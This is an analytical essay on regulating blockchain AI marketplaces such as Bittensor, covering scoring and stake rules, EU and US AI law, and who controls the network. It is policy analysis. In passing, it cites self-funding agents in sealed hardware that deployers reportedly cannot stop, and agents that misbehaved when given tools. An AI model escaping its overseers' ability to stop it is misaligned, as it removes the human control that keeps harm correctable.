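# Oversight of blockchain-based decentralized AI marketplaces

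## What is a blockchain-based AI marketplace and how does one work?

A blockchain-based AI marketplace is a network that matches buyers and suppliers of AI services, computing power or models through a shared digital ledger, with payment in tokens. On an ordinary cloud platform, one company signs up suppliers, bills customers and can close accounts. On these networks, software handles most of these tasks, and many are permissionless, meaning anyone who follows the software's rules can take part without approval or an identity check. The largest is Bittensor, whose token is TAO.

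For oversight, the worry is that such a network lacks what regulators normally rely on: an operator who answers for the service, a way to stop it, and contributors whom somebody can identify. Bittensor's white paper invites the worry. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, quote its description of miners, the network's suppliers, "who can exist globally and anonymously". But the word "decentralized" settles very little. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, count a system as decentralized AI if it meets "some or all" of five tests, which concern data, computing, model ownership, incentives and governance. A network could pass on incentives and fail on governance. (Both papers come largely from FLock.io, which runs a competing network.)

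### The parts

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. They group new transactions into blocks, agree on each block and link it cryptographically to the one before, so that nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. A token is a unit of value on that record. A smart contract is a program stored there that runs as written when somebody calls it. Only some contracts have a key holder who can change them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) classes blockchains as "trusted computers", meaning systems that assure outsiders that a program ran as specified, though not that the program was a good idea.

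Blockchains do not keep data private by default, so developers use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read.

Stake is the tokens a participant locks up to gain influence or rewards. On many blockchains, stake determines who may act as a validator, checking transactions and producing blocks. Bittensor has two kinds of validator, which are often confused. Blockchain validators produce blocks for the whole network, while subnet validators grade AI work in one of its markets and decide which suppliers get paid. People who mention Bittensor's validators usually mean subnet validators.

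Every network also needs a way to change its rules. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), holders of a governance token vote, and each vote is weighted by the number of tokens behind it. A simpler option is a multisig, an account or upgrade right that can be used only when several private-key holders sign. Most users see none of this and reach the network through a front end, a website or app that somebody runs on ordinary servers.

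### Four kinds of network

Markets for AI output pay for finished work, such as an answer, a prediction or a trained model. The main example, Bittensor, is made up of subnets, which are separate markets that each have their own task, owner and scoring rules.

In markets for computing power, customers rent machines. On Akash, a customer describes a job, providers with spare servers bid for it, and the blockchain records the lease. io.net pools graphics processors from many owners. Customers decide what to run on the machines, so a supplier may know less about the AI service than anyone else involved. Registered supply is a poor guide to real supply. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that io.net lists 327,000 devices, of which roughly 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The total includes old registrations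 and fake devices registered in a 2024 attack.

Some marketplaces, such as SingularityNET, are built around a service registry. Developers list their AI services in this registry, which is on the blockchain, and buyers pay through escrow, as *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) describes. The models run wherever the developers choose to host them. SingularityNET also has a foundation that leads strategy and funds projects alongside the token votes, so at least one party there can be identified and located.

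The fourth kind hosts autonomous agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. Phala, for instance, rents out machines with TEEs. A developer can put an agent and the keys to a crypto wallet inside a TEE, which lets the agent hold and spend money. The machine's owner can see neither the agent's data nor its keys, so this design hides more from its suppliers than the other three do.

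These categories overlap. Lui and colleagues classify Bittensor under model training, but three of its best-known subnets, Chutes, Targon and Lium, mostly sell computing power or access to models running on it.

### One request through Bittensor

Someone who wants the network to pay strangers' computers to answer questions with a language model must first register a subnet, for a fee in TAO. The registrant becomes the subnet owner and writes its incentive mechanism, which sets what suppliers must do, how validators test them and how the test results become scores. The owner is whoever holds the owner key, which can be a pseudonymous developer or a listed company. According to Astrid Intelligence's *Subnet 127 update*, an announcement to investors in Britain, the company retains the owner key of subnet 127 and books the subnet's revenues and costs.

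Miners run the machines that produce the answers. According to Bittensor's *The network*, a subnet has 256 places by default for miners and validators together, and once it is full, each newcomer replaces the lowest-ranked participant whose initial protection has expired. Competition for places is supposed to keep quality up.

According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, a validator must have at least 1,000 tokens' worth of stake behind it, and by default only the 128 participants with the most stake in a subnet may grade miners. Holders who do not want to run a validator can lend their stake to one and share its earnings. A validator sends a question over the internet to a miner's machine, grades the answer by the subnet owner's rule, and sends only the grade to the chain. By default, the chain combines the grades and pays out rewards every 360 blocks, or about every 72 minutes at 12 seconds a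 block.

Paying customers can also send questions to the same miners, typically through a front end that the subnet's team runs. But the cycle doesn't require customers, because miners can earn emissions, the newly created tokens that the network pays to its contributors, just by answering validators' test questions.

### How grades become payments

Simply averaging the grades would let biased validators skew the result. A storage network can demand cryptographic proof that a file is still there, but whether one paragraph answers a question better than another is a matter of judgement. A validator that also runs miners, or takes money from them, can therefore grade those miners generously without any single grade being provably wrong. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the network's remedy, which is to cap every grade at a level that enough of the stake supports.

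In symbols, let $S_i$ be validator $i$'s share of the stake and $W_{ij}$ the score it gives miner $j$. The consensus score is the highest level $w$ that validators holding at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the stake met or exceeded:

$$\overline{W}_j = \max\Big\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge \kappa\Big\}$$

Any score above that level is lowered to it, and the miner's result is the stake-weighted sum of the trimmed scores, $R_j = \sum_i S_i \min(W_{ij}, \overline{W}_j)$. The default for $\kappa$ is one half. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, only the network's root governance can change it, not a subnet owner.

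If three validators with 50%, 30% and 20% of the stake give one miner 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the cap is 0.6. Validators with 70% of the stake give the miner at least 0.6, which is enough support, while only 20% of the stake supports 0.9.

| Share of stake | Score given | Score after the cap | Stake × capped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
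| **Result** | | | **0.57** |

Without the cap, the result would be 0.63. To calculate the miner's payment, the chain divides 0.57 by the sum of all miners' results in the subnet. The chain scales each validator's scores to add up to one, so a score of 0.9 means the validator put nine tenths of its weight on one miner.

The cap also reduces what the generous validator earns. Validators earn from the miners they back, in proportion to their stake times their capped score. In the example, the third validator's claim on this miner falls from about 29% (0.18 of 0.63) to about 21% (0.12 of 0.57). The drop happens gradually because each round makes up only a tenth of the running claim, and past rounds make up the rest.

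If two validators swap grades, so that the one with 50% of the stake gives 0.9 and the one with 20% gives 0.6, half the stake supports 0.9. The cap rises to 0.9, and the miner's result is 0.72. The rule restrains validators with a minority of the stake but not a majority, even if a single validator holds that majority. Bittensor acknowledges that its guarantee assumes most of the stake is honest. Disagreement among graders weakens the guarantee further. In the project's simulations, honest stake that starts at 60% keeps its position if honest miners deliver 60% of the useful work and all graders on a side agree. When grades scatter by 40% around their average, honest miners have to deliver 73%. Manipulation is easier to hide where quality is harder to judge, which is a problem for having validators grade something as contestable as harmfulness.

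It is less clear how closely pay follows grades in practice. In records up to February 2025, Lui and Sun found that miners' rewards correlated only weakly (0.10 to 0.30) with "trust", a measure of validators' agreement about them, and more strongly (0.50 to 0.80) with the miners' own stake. They interpret this as stake driving pay. But a miner's own stake does not enter the formula above, so some of the correlation may arise because well-paid miners accumulate tokens.

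Lui and Sun give a fixed division of a subnet's payouts, with 41% going to miners, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the subnet owner. Those figures are still widely repeated but are now only the default. Bittensor currently lets owners change the split, as long as miners get at least 33% and validators no more than 50%. According to Bittensor's *owner_cut_enabled*, most owners can also set their own cut to zero.

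### What February 2025 changed

The scoring rule divides money within a subnet, and a separate rule divides it between subnets. Until February 2025, Bittensor's 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share. An upgrade called dynamic TAO then replaced that system and gave every subnet its own token, known as alpha, which trades against TAO in an automated pool. Staking TAO in a subnet now means buying its alpha, and contributors are paid in alpha.

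The aim was to let buyers of these tokens, rather than a committee of large validators, decide which subnets deserve support. The formula has kept changing since. From November 2025 to June 2026, shares depended on the flow of staking into and out of each subnet, and Bittensor then returned to using prices. The chain now takes a slow-moving average of each subnet's alpha price and calculates its share of the total. It then reduces smaller shares proportionally more than larger ones. A subnet at the midpoint, normally the share of the 32nd-ranked subnet, keeps half its share. One at twice that level keeps about 89%, and one at half that level keeps about 11%. The chain then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%.

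No body now has to review what a subnet does before it receives money, because having a popular token is enough. Bittensor's payment rules are part of the blockchain's own software, and the rule for dividing money between subnets has had at least four versions since early 2025. Somebody can therefore change the rules, and who that is matters for any claim that nobody is in charge.

### What the chain records

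For payments, a blockchain comes close to being the perfect audit trail it is often advertised as. Lui and Sun could download 6.66 million daily records covering 121,567 Bittensor wallets over almost two years, including each wallet's stake, rewards and validator ratings. Few regulators have comparable records for a conventional AI company.

None of those records contains a question or an answer. In Bittensor's design the work itself happens off the chain, on ordinary machines that miners own or rent, and other networks have made the same choice. Of the ten AI-token projects that Mafrur compares, only one, Cortex, runs its models on the blockchain itself. Everyone else uses the chain for payment and coordination, because having many computers repeat a large model's every calculation would be absurdly expensive. An investigator with the complete Bittensor ledger could establish that a certain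 key earned a certain amount in a certain subnet on a certain day. What the miner produced, which model produced it and who asked would have to come from the machines' operators or from whoever runs the front end. (Proving that a miner ran the promised model is a hard technical problem of its own.)

The consensus formula has no term for harm, so safety depends on each subnet's scoring rule. If the rule rewards speed and accuracy, a miner that answers a request for malware quickly and correctly earns more than one that refuses. Penalizing such answers makes refusal more profitable. The subnet's owner writes the rule and validators apply it, but the network pays out whether the subnet has a strict safety policy or none.

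As a partial exception, validators who object to a subnet can put all their weight on the owner's own key, and the chain then destroys ("burns") the miners' portion instead of paying it. Bittensor's *Code of conduct* calls coordinated burning a "critical means" of limiting subnets that act maliciously or irresponsibly. The chain also reduces the subnet's share of new TAO in proportion to the miner pay withheld. But the half-of-stake rule applies here too, so a lone objector's weight on the owner's key is cut to the level the majority supports, which will usually be zero. Bittensor also says the outcome depends on validators' independent decisions, with no "official law code" behind it. Burning doesn't shut down any machines, so a subnet with enough paying customers could keep running.

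### Size, customers and subsidy

These networks are small compared with the AI industry, and even with the rest of crypto. Wu puts all AI and decentralized computing tokens together at 1–2% of the crypto market's value. TAO had a market value of about $3.4 billion in May 2026. Bevah (2026), in *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today*, reports a price of $264.83 on 7 September, which values the roughly 11.2 million TAO issued at just under $3 billion. Brooks (2026), in *TAO’s 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit*, reports that TAO lost 10.9% in a day in mid-November, so any dollar figure here will soon be out of date.

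The number of subnets has roughly doubled since Lui and Sun studied 64 of them. Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* counted 128 some time after April 2026, with about 20% of circulating TAO staked in them. Gaspar owns a business that sells data on subnets. There may be room for more by now. A July advertisement, *Bittensor Prognose sieht 472 Dollar bis Jahresende nach Verdopplung der Subnet-Kapazität* (2026), says the limit is rising to 256, though a higher limit does not guarantee more working markets.

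No public count of paying customers seems to exist, and the revenue figures are hard to reconcile. Wu puts Bittensor's revenue at $43 million for the first quarter of 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain infrastructure vendor, describes this as user fees, excluding emissions. But TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s AI Compute Subnets Collectively Reach $20M ARR*, an undated article on a site devoted to the network, puts the computing subnets' combined revenue at $20 million a year, or about $5 million a quarter.

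The $43 million can be checked against figures for Chutes, which Wu calls the leading subnet. AMBCrypto, citing the research firm Pine Analytics, values the emissions to Chutes at $52 million a year. Wu, drawing on the same firm, says Chutes pays out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers, which implies customer income of $1.3 million to $2.6 million a year. If so, the rest of the network would have had to take in more than $40 million in three months, with hardly any public trace of who paid. The $43 million may rest on a broader definition of revenue than BlockEden.xyz's, or it may be wrong. It should not carry much weight until somebody publishes the accounts behind it.

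The subsidy is easier to measure because the chain issues it publicly. Bittensor issues about 3,600 TAO a day, worth roughly $950,000 at September's price, or $87 million a quarter. Its value to contributors is less certain, since they receive alpha and have to sell it. If the $43 million figure is right, customers supply about a third of the combined income. On TAO Daily's figure, which leaves out subnets that sell something other than computing, they supply about a twentieth. Either way, most of the money comes from emissions, whose value depends on people wanting to hold the token. On these numbers, a regulator who cut a subnet off from its customers would remove less than half of its income.

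Akash is smaller and easier to understand. According to Wu, it earned about $1 million in lease revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and less in dollar terms in the following quarters.

Bittensor's subsidy, paid in newly issued TAO, will not halve again until around the start of 2030. The next halving happens when total issuance reaches 15.75 million TAO. Issuance was 11.2 million in August 2026 and grows by 3,600 a day. AMBCrypto relays a projection that emissions will halve again in late 2026 or 2027, after the first halving in December 2025, but issuance will not reach the threshold by then at this rate.

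## What do AI rules assume about the party they regulate?

To require a safety test or an incident report, an AI law has to specify who is responsible for it. This is usually the company that built the system or the business that uses it.

A made-up case shows how well the assumptions in AI rules fit a permissionless network. A company releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. An unknown person trains it a little further so that it stops adding warnings to medical answers, then posts the altered copy online. Forty anonymous miners in a Bittensor-style subnet serve this copy, and the public reaches it through a free chatbot website. The chatbot tells a user in Lyon to stop taking a prescribed heart drug, and the user ends up in hospital. Did anyone have a legal duty to test the chatbot, take it down or report the incident?

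### Roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU that agrees in writing to carry out a provider's duties. Importers and distributors also have duties.

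Providers under the EU AI Act don't have to charge money or be companies, so a developer using a pseudonym can violate it. The Act also covers foreign providers and deployers if their system's output is used in the EU, according to the scope clause reproduced in ETO Agora, a database of AI legislation.

The Act regulates a model separately from a product built on it. In the example, the original developer supplies a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which others can build into products. The website operator supplies an AI system, the chatbot. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model's provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give product builders the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative. Some models are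 capable enough that the Act treats them as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must also notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository as the provider, not the repository's host. If a consortium has a model built, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself. A subnet owner who sets a training task and has miners carry it out looks a lot like a coordinator, but the Guidelines don't discuss token networks.

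They do discuss people who alter models, and the result is odd. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Stripping the warnings from medical answers takes nowhere near that much. The unknown person therefore probably owes nothing as a model provider, and unmasking them wouldn't change that. (The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.)

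### Who would owe each duty

The EU AI Act's stricter duties on products, such as testing before sale, apply to "high-risk" systems. Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and documentation. If the provider advertises it for diagnosis or treatment, EU medical-device law probably treats the chatbot as a medical device, and a device that needs outside certification counts as high-risk. If the provider advertises it as a general assistant, the same model giving the same answers will usually fall into neither category. The European Commission was still working out how to draw this distinction in July 2026, when it issued the draft guidelines that Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes.

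Even a chatbot sold as a medical device does not yet have to meet the European Union's rules for high-risk AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

The same postponement covers the rule that can make an outsider a provider. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties. The law firm Freshfields adds that this also happens when someone turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, and gives the example of a third party's use of a chatbot.

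| Duty | Who owes it under the EU AI Act | In the medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Providers of systemic-risk models notify the Commission; providers of systems for the listed sensitive uses enter them in an EU database | The original developer, if its model poses systemic risk; nobody for the chatbot |
| Testing | Providers of systemic-risk models and of high-risk systems | The original developer, on the same condition; the website operator from August 2028, if it sells the chatbot as medical |
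| Incident reports | The same providers | The same parties, on the same conditions |
| Withdrawal | Whichever party an authority orders to act | The website operator can take the chatbot offline; nobody can call back the altered copies |

The website operator appears repeatedly because it offers the chatbot to the public under its own name, while the 40 miners are absent because the Act's definitions fit them badly. A miner might be a distributor (which makes a system available), a deployer, or just a supplier of computing power. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, was still drafting guidelines on how responsibility divides along the supply chain.

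Little of this depends on the blockchain. If a well-known company ran the same general assistant on its own servers, the Act would not require registration, pre-market testing or incident reports either, unless the company's model posed systemic risk. The company would have to make sure the user in Lyon knew they were talking to a machine. The website operator has the same duty. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the Digital Omnibus did not postpone this duty. Medical-device and liability law apply separately, and may matter more to an injured patient than the AI Act.

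Anonymity matters more once a regulator tries to enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, have a model recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.) For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can also enter business premises in the EU, examine the books, question staff and order access to the system. All these powers require a provider that has an address or at least responds to correspondence.

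When the parties behind a system are unknown, it can even be unclear which regulator is in charge. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises a system if the same provider or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. Most other cases go to national authorities. Under the Digital Omnibus, a national authority that asks the AI Office to take up a case must name the provider or deployer. The AI Office can also open a case on its own initiative, so a missing name doesn't rule out a case, but someone still has to receive any order it issues.

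### Do token rewards count as monetization?

Open-source release removes some of the duties on model providers. To qualify, a provider has to publish the model's parameters and let everyone use, change and share the model without payment. The provider then no longer has to prepare documentation for regulators and product builders or, if based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, and systemic-risk models get no exemption. Waiving the representative complicates oversight, because that duty would have given regulators a contact in the EU.

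A developer who monetizes the model loses the exemption. The European Commission defines monetization broadly, to include charging for commercial use, making users buy support, and offering the model only on the developer's own paid platform. A free platform also counts if it shows paid advertisements. Optional paid extras don't count, and neither do transactions between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of business. It is unclear how anyone would establish that an anonymous wallet belongs to a microenterprise.

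The Guidelines don't mention tokens, and no authority appears to have said whether token rewards count as monetization. A fee that users must pay in tokens looks like an ordinary price. Emissions are harder to classify because miners receive them whether or not any user pays. The closest comparison is advertising, where the user pays nothing and the money comes from someone else. For emissions, the money comes from existing token holders, whose share of the supply shrinks. By that logic, a developer who offered a model only through its own subnet and collected the owner's share of emissions would probably be monetizing it.

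The original developer in the medical example probably isn't, because it receives none of the tokens and anyone can still download its model for free. A court could reasonably see the advertising comparison differently, but losing the exemption would only bring back the paperwork and the representative, without requiring anyone to check the medical answers.

### California and New York

The main US state laws on advanced AI cover even less of the example. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to the Californian text. Both laws cover developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

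Those companies have to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Only the original developer could fall under either law. The person who altered the model, the miners, the subnet owner and the website operator did not train a model of that size, and probably none of them earns half a billion dollars a year. Even the original developer would probably have nothing to report. SB 53's reportable incidents concern catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and harm after somebody steals its parameters or tampers with them without authorization. Bad advice that harms one patient doesn't fit, and a licence that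 lets anyone modify the model makes the alteration authorized. SB 53, which California wrote for a handful of well-known companies, also contains no general duty to withdraw a dangerous model.

### Hu and Rong's two gaps

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that decentralized AI defeats regulation that works by telling somebody what to do and expecting that person to do it. They call this "normative address" and say that licences, safety assessments and fines all involve it. In their account, even a rule that seems to act on the technology, such as a requirement to build in privacy protections, is an instruction to the people who build it.

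Such an instruction works only under four conditions. The party being instructed must be identifiable, others must be able to observe whether it complies, and a government must have authority over it. The party must also be responsive, which for Hu and Rong means both that it is willing to obey and that acting on it is enough to change what the system does.

The parties in the medical example differ widely in how well they meet these conditions. The website operator may meet all four. It has a domain name and probably a hosting bill, anyone can check the chatbot by asking it questions, and the operator can block medical topics or close the site. A government may be able to reach the operator, depending on where the operator lives. The original developer is easy to find but can't alter copies that other people hold. The miners are hard to identify, and a regulator that found three of them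 would remove only three of the 40 machines.

Hu and Rong describe two ways regulation can fail. An accountability gap exists when no identifiable party can be held responsible for a system. An incapacitation gap exists when a responsible party is known, but acting against that party does not stop or change the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, which kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison. They consider either gap alone enough to defeat regulation by instruction.

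The accountability gap resembles an older problem in ethics called "many hands". When a bridge collapses after hundreds of people worked on it, each may have contributed too little to deserve the blame. Later writers described a "responsibility gap", in which the people involved could not foresee or control what a machine did. Hu and Rong say their gap goes further because both older problems assume that some responsible human is present. In their most extreme case, a program pays for its own computing, holds its own money and has no human in charge.

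In the medical example, a person altered the model, people own the 40 machines, and somebody registered the subnet and built the website, though some of these people are hidden. Hu and Rong's wording covers both hidden people and the absence of anyone responsible, since they write of a principal whom nobody can identify and also of a missing "category of responsible agent". The difference matters because a hidden person can make a mistake, get caught and face existing penalties, whereas an investigation can't find someone who doesn't exist. For most marketplaces, the accountability gap is a claim about how hard investigation is, which evidence can settle.

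### Is partial decentralization enough?

Hu and Rong divide decentralized AI into six layers: the model, its training, the computing power, the software that turns a model into an agent, the agent's identity, and ownership. They argue that governance can fail even if no layer is fully decentralized, because partial decentralization in several layers adds up to a system that "no single intervention point can govern".

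If that is right, it covers nearly every network in this field. But Hu and Rong's clearest cases are highly decentralized. One is Tornado Cash, whose core code nobody could change. The other is Spore.fun, an experiment with self-funding agents that run in sealed hardware and that, they say, even the original deployers cannot stop. For less decentralized systems, they make a weaker claim, that partial decentralization is enough to "unsettle" the assumptions behind existing rules. The evidence they add is about centralized agents that behaved badly when given memory and tools. It shows that agents can be dangerous, but it is not relevant to whether a regulator could find or stop a partly decentralized one.

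Decentralizing more layers of a service also does not necessarily make it harder to control. The chatbot in the example needs the altered model, machines to run it, a scoring rule that rewards the miners, and a website. Anyone who can remove or change one of these can interrupt the service, however decentralized the other three are. For example, the subnet owner could rewrite the scoring rule so that dangerous medical answers earn less, without knowing who the miners are.

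Hu and Rong's reply to this is that the parts can be replaced. An agent on an ordinary cloud service can move to a permissionless network when a regulator applies pressure, so it's enough that the option exists and is getting cheaper. If the website were taken down, somebody else could put up a copy the next day. I think partial decentralization defeats regulation if the people who want a service can replace each part faster and more cheaply than regulators can remove it.

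The paper doesn't measure either side of that race. The outcome surely differs between a website, which someone can copy in an afternoon, and a subnet with established miners and a traded token.

EU authorities also have at least one power that doesn't depend on finding the provider. Under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which also apply to AI systems, an authority with no other effective way to deal with a serious risk can require the removal of online content. If that fails, it can have internet companies restrict access to the site. This still depends on instructing those companies, so Hu and Rong are right that regulation needs an addressee, but the addressee doesn't have to be whoever built or runs the AI.

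Wu argues more narrowly that existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an AI agent, but leave responsibility unresolved when an anonymous developer deploys one on decentralized infrastructure. This claim fits the evidence better.

### What the marketplace adds to an open-weight release

Much of what goes wrong in the medical example could happen without a blockchain. Once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone can alter them in private, post the result under a false name and let others run it. The company can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. Hu and Rong cite a review of open-weight models which concludes that none of the standard safety tools for closed models, such as filters and central monitoring, gives reliable assurance once the parameters are public. Both gaps therefore already exist in some form, because the person who altered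 the model is unknown and the original developer, though known, can't undo the release.

EU lawmakers have accepted this limit in one area. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026 according to AKOS. According to the law's preamble, providers who keep effective control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could be expected to follow up reports of misuse. Corrective measures have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and the preamble gives open-source release as an example. That is fair to a developer who can't do more, but it leaves the altered copies in circulation.

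The marketplace makes the altered model easier to use, keep online and find. Without it, the user in Lyon would need a suitable computer and some technical skill, or would have to find someone willing to host the model. The network hosts it on 40 machines, so the service can survive the loss of several. A volunteer who hosts a dubious medical chatbot may lose interest or run out of money, but emissions keep paying the network's miners even if no patient ever uses the site. A subnet listing and a public website also bring the model to people who would never have searched a repository for it.

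An ordinary hosting company could supply all three, but it would usually have a name, a bank account and terms of service, and it could close the modifier's account. On the network, no single miner can cut the modifier off from the other 39.

The marketplace still gives regulators more evidence and more points of control than a private download does. Someone who runs the altered model on a laptop at home leaves no public trace, while the subnet has an owner key, a scoring rule that somebody can edit, a website and a permanent record of what each wallet earned. Closing the website would protect most of the patients who came through it, even if all 40 miners stayed online and kept collecting tokens.

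## Who actually controls these networks?

On Bittensor, people who stake tokens decide which miners get paid, but the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network, and three keyholders it appointed produce the blocks and approve the software. Bittensor therefore has an operator, although the foundation's roadmap has included a handover since 2023.

### Who holds the stake

Lui and Sun used their daily wallet records, which cover all 64 subnets from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025, to measure how concentrated influence over grading was. The richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake in the median subnet, and less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority of the stake, which is enough under Bittensor's scoring rule to decide which miners earn anything.

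Lui and Sun also report two standard measures of concentration. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every wallet holds the same amount, to 1, when one wallet holds everything. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of all holders' squared shares, so ten equal holders give 0.1 and a single holder gives 1. The average Gini coefficient for stake was 0.98, close to the single-holder value of 1, but the average HHI was only 0.14, about what seven equal holders would produce. An HHI of 0.14 is unconcentrated by the US antitrust cut-offs that Lui and Sun quote.

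The two measures differ because most wallets belonged to miners, who can work with very little stake. Thousands of nearly empty wallets push the Gini coefficient towards 1 and make "the richest 1%" a fairly large group, but they barely affect the HHI. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. The median HHI, 0.09, corresponds to 11 equal holders, of whom six would make a majority.

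These figures measure concentration among wallets, and one person can own several, so the true concentration could be higher. A large validator may also be voting with tokens that thousands of holders have lent it and could withdraw. Lui and Sun leave lending to future work. They propose ignoring any stake a wallet holds above the 88th percentile, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could get around this cap by splitting tokens among more wallets, though each would need its own place in the subnet.

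Whoever holds a majority of the stake in a Bittensor subnet controls pay there, but not which transactions enter the blockchain. Lui and Sun call such a majority a "51% attack", but the analogy with Bitcoin is misleading, because someone with most of Bitcoin's computing power can censor or reverse transactions.

Lui and Sun work for a competitor, but the ledger is public, so anyone can repeat their calculations. A bigger problem is that their data end the day before the dynamic TAO upgrade, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study since. In their data, older and larger subnets were less concentrated, but the number of subnets has since doubled, so many are young. The only recent clue is that the root network, a network-wide staking pool with a limited number of validator places, held nearly half of all TAO in July 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*.

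### Who produces blocks and signs upgrades

Bittensor's blockchain uses proof of authority, in which a fixed set of approved parties produces the blocks. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that a block becomes final once authorities with more than two-thirds of the voting weight agree to it. Anyone can run a computer that checks and relays blocks, but neither that nor owning TAO gives them a say. Bittensor's draft roadmap from February 2026 says the Opentensor Foundation will lose direct control of block production when proof of authority ends, which implies it has that control now. The foundation halted ordinary transactions in July 2024, after a theft.

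An even greater power is "sudo", named after the command that gives a computer's administrator unrestricted rights. Whoever holds it can replace the chain's software and change the list of block producers. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, it belongs to the "triumvirate", a multisig that requires any two of three Opentensor Foundation keys. The keyholders, whom the page doesn't name, are developers who have had their keys since early in the network's history.

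Bittensor stores its rules on the chain as a program, so an upgrade signed by the keyholders can take effect on other people's computers without their installing anything. In Bitcoin, each computer's owner chooses whether to install new rules. Someone who objects to a Bittensor upgrade can stop following the chain or try to start a rival version, but can't keep the old rules on the existing chain.

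Large stakers used to have a formal check on the triumvirate. According to a December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance*, the triumvirate's proposals needed approval from more than half of a "Senate" made up of the largest validators. Developers have since removed the Senate from the software, and Bittensor now has no on-chain voting. Formal control was more concentrated in mid-2026 than 18 months earlier.

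### The Covenant AI dispute

In April 2026 one of Bittensor's most prominent developers accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of running the network alone. Covenant AI operated three subnets and had trained Covenant-72B, the network's best-known language model. On 9 April its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare's statement, which says Steeves "maintains effective control over the triumvirate" and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also accused Steeves of four specific acts against Covenant AI:

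- suspending emissions to its subnets;
- removing its power to moderate its own chat channels;
- withdrawing support for its subnet infrastructure;
- timing large token sales to put pressure on the company.

Steeves replied the next day, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because the subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all their miners' pay. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He said he didn't understand the accusation about infrastructure. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in Covenant AI's channel, saying that Dare was removing honest criticism. This shows control over a chat server, which is much less power than control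 over a blockchain.

The two men's accounts of emissions may describe the same events. Emissions still followed staking flows in April, so a large holder could reduce a subnet's share just by selling, and burning miners' pay would have reduced it too. If Steeves's sales were as small as he said, they probably had little effect. The ledger records token sales and uses of sudo, so it could help settle this, but neither of The Block's articles reports that anybody checked it.

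Steeves didn't respond to the claim that he controls the triumvirate. Under a two-of-three rule, he can't approve an upgrade alone unless he holds a second key or directs someone who does. The blockchain shows which keys signed, but not who told the keyholders to sign.

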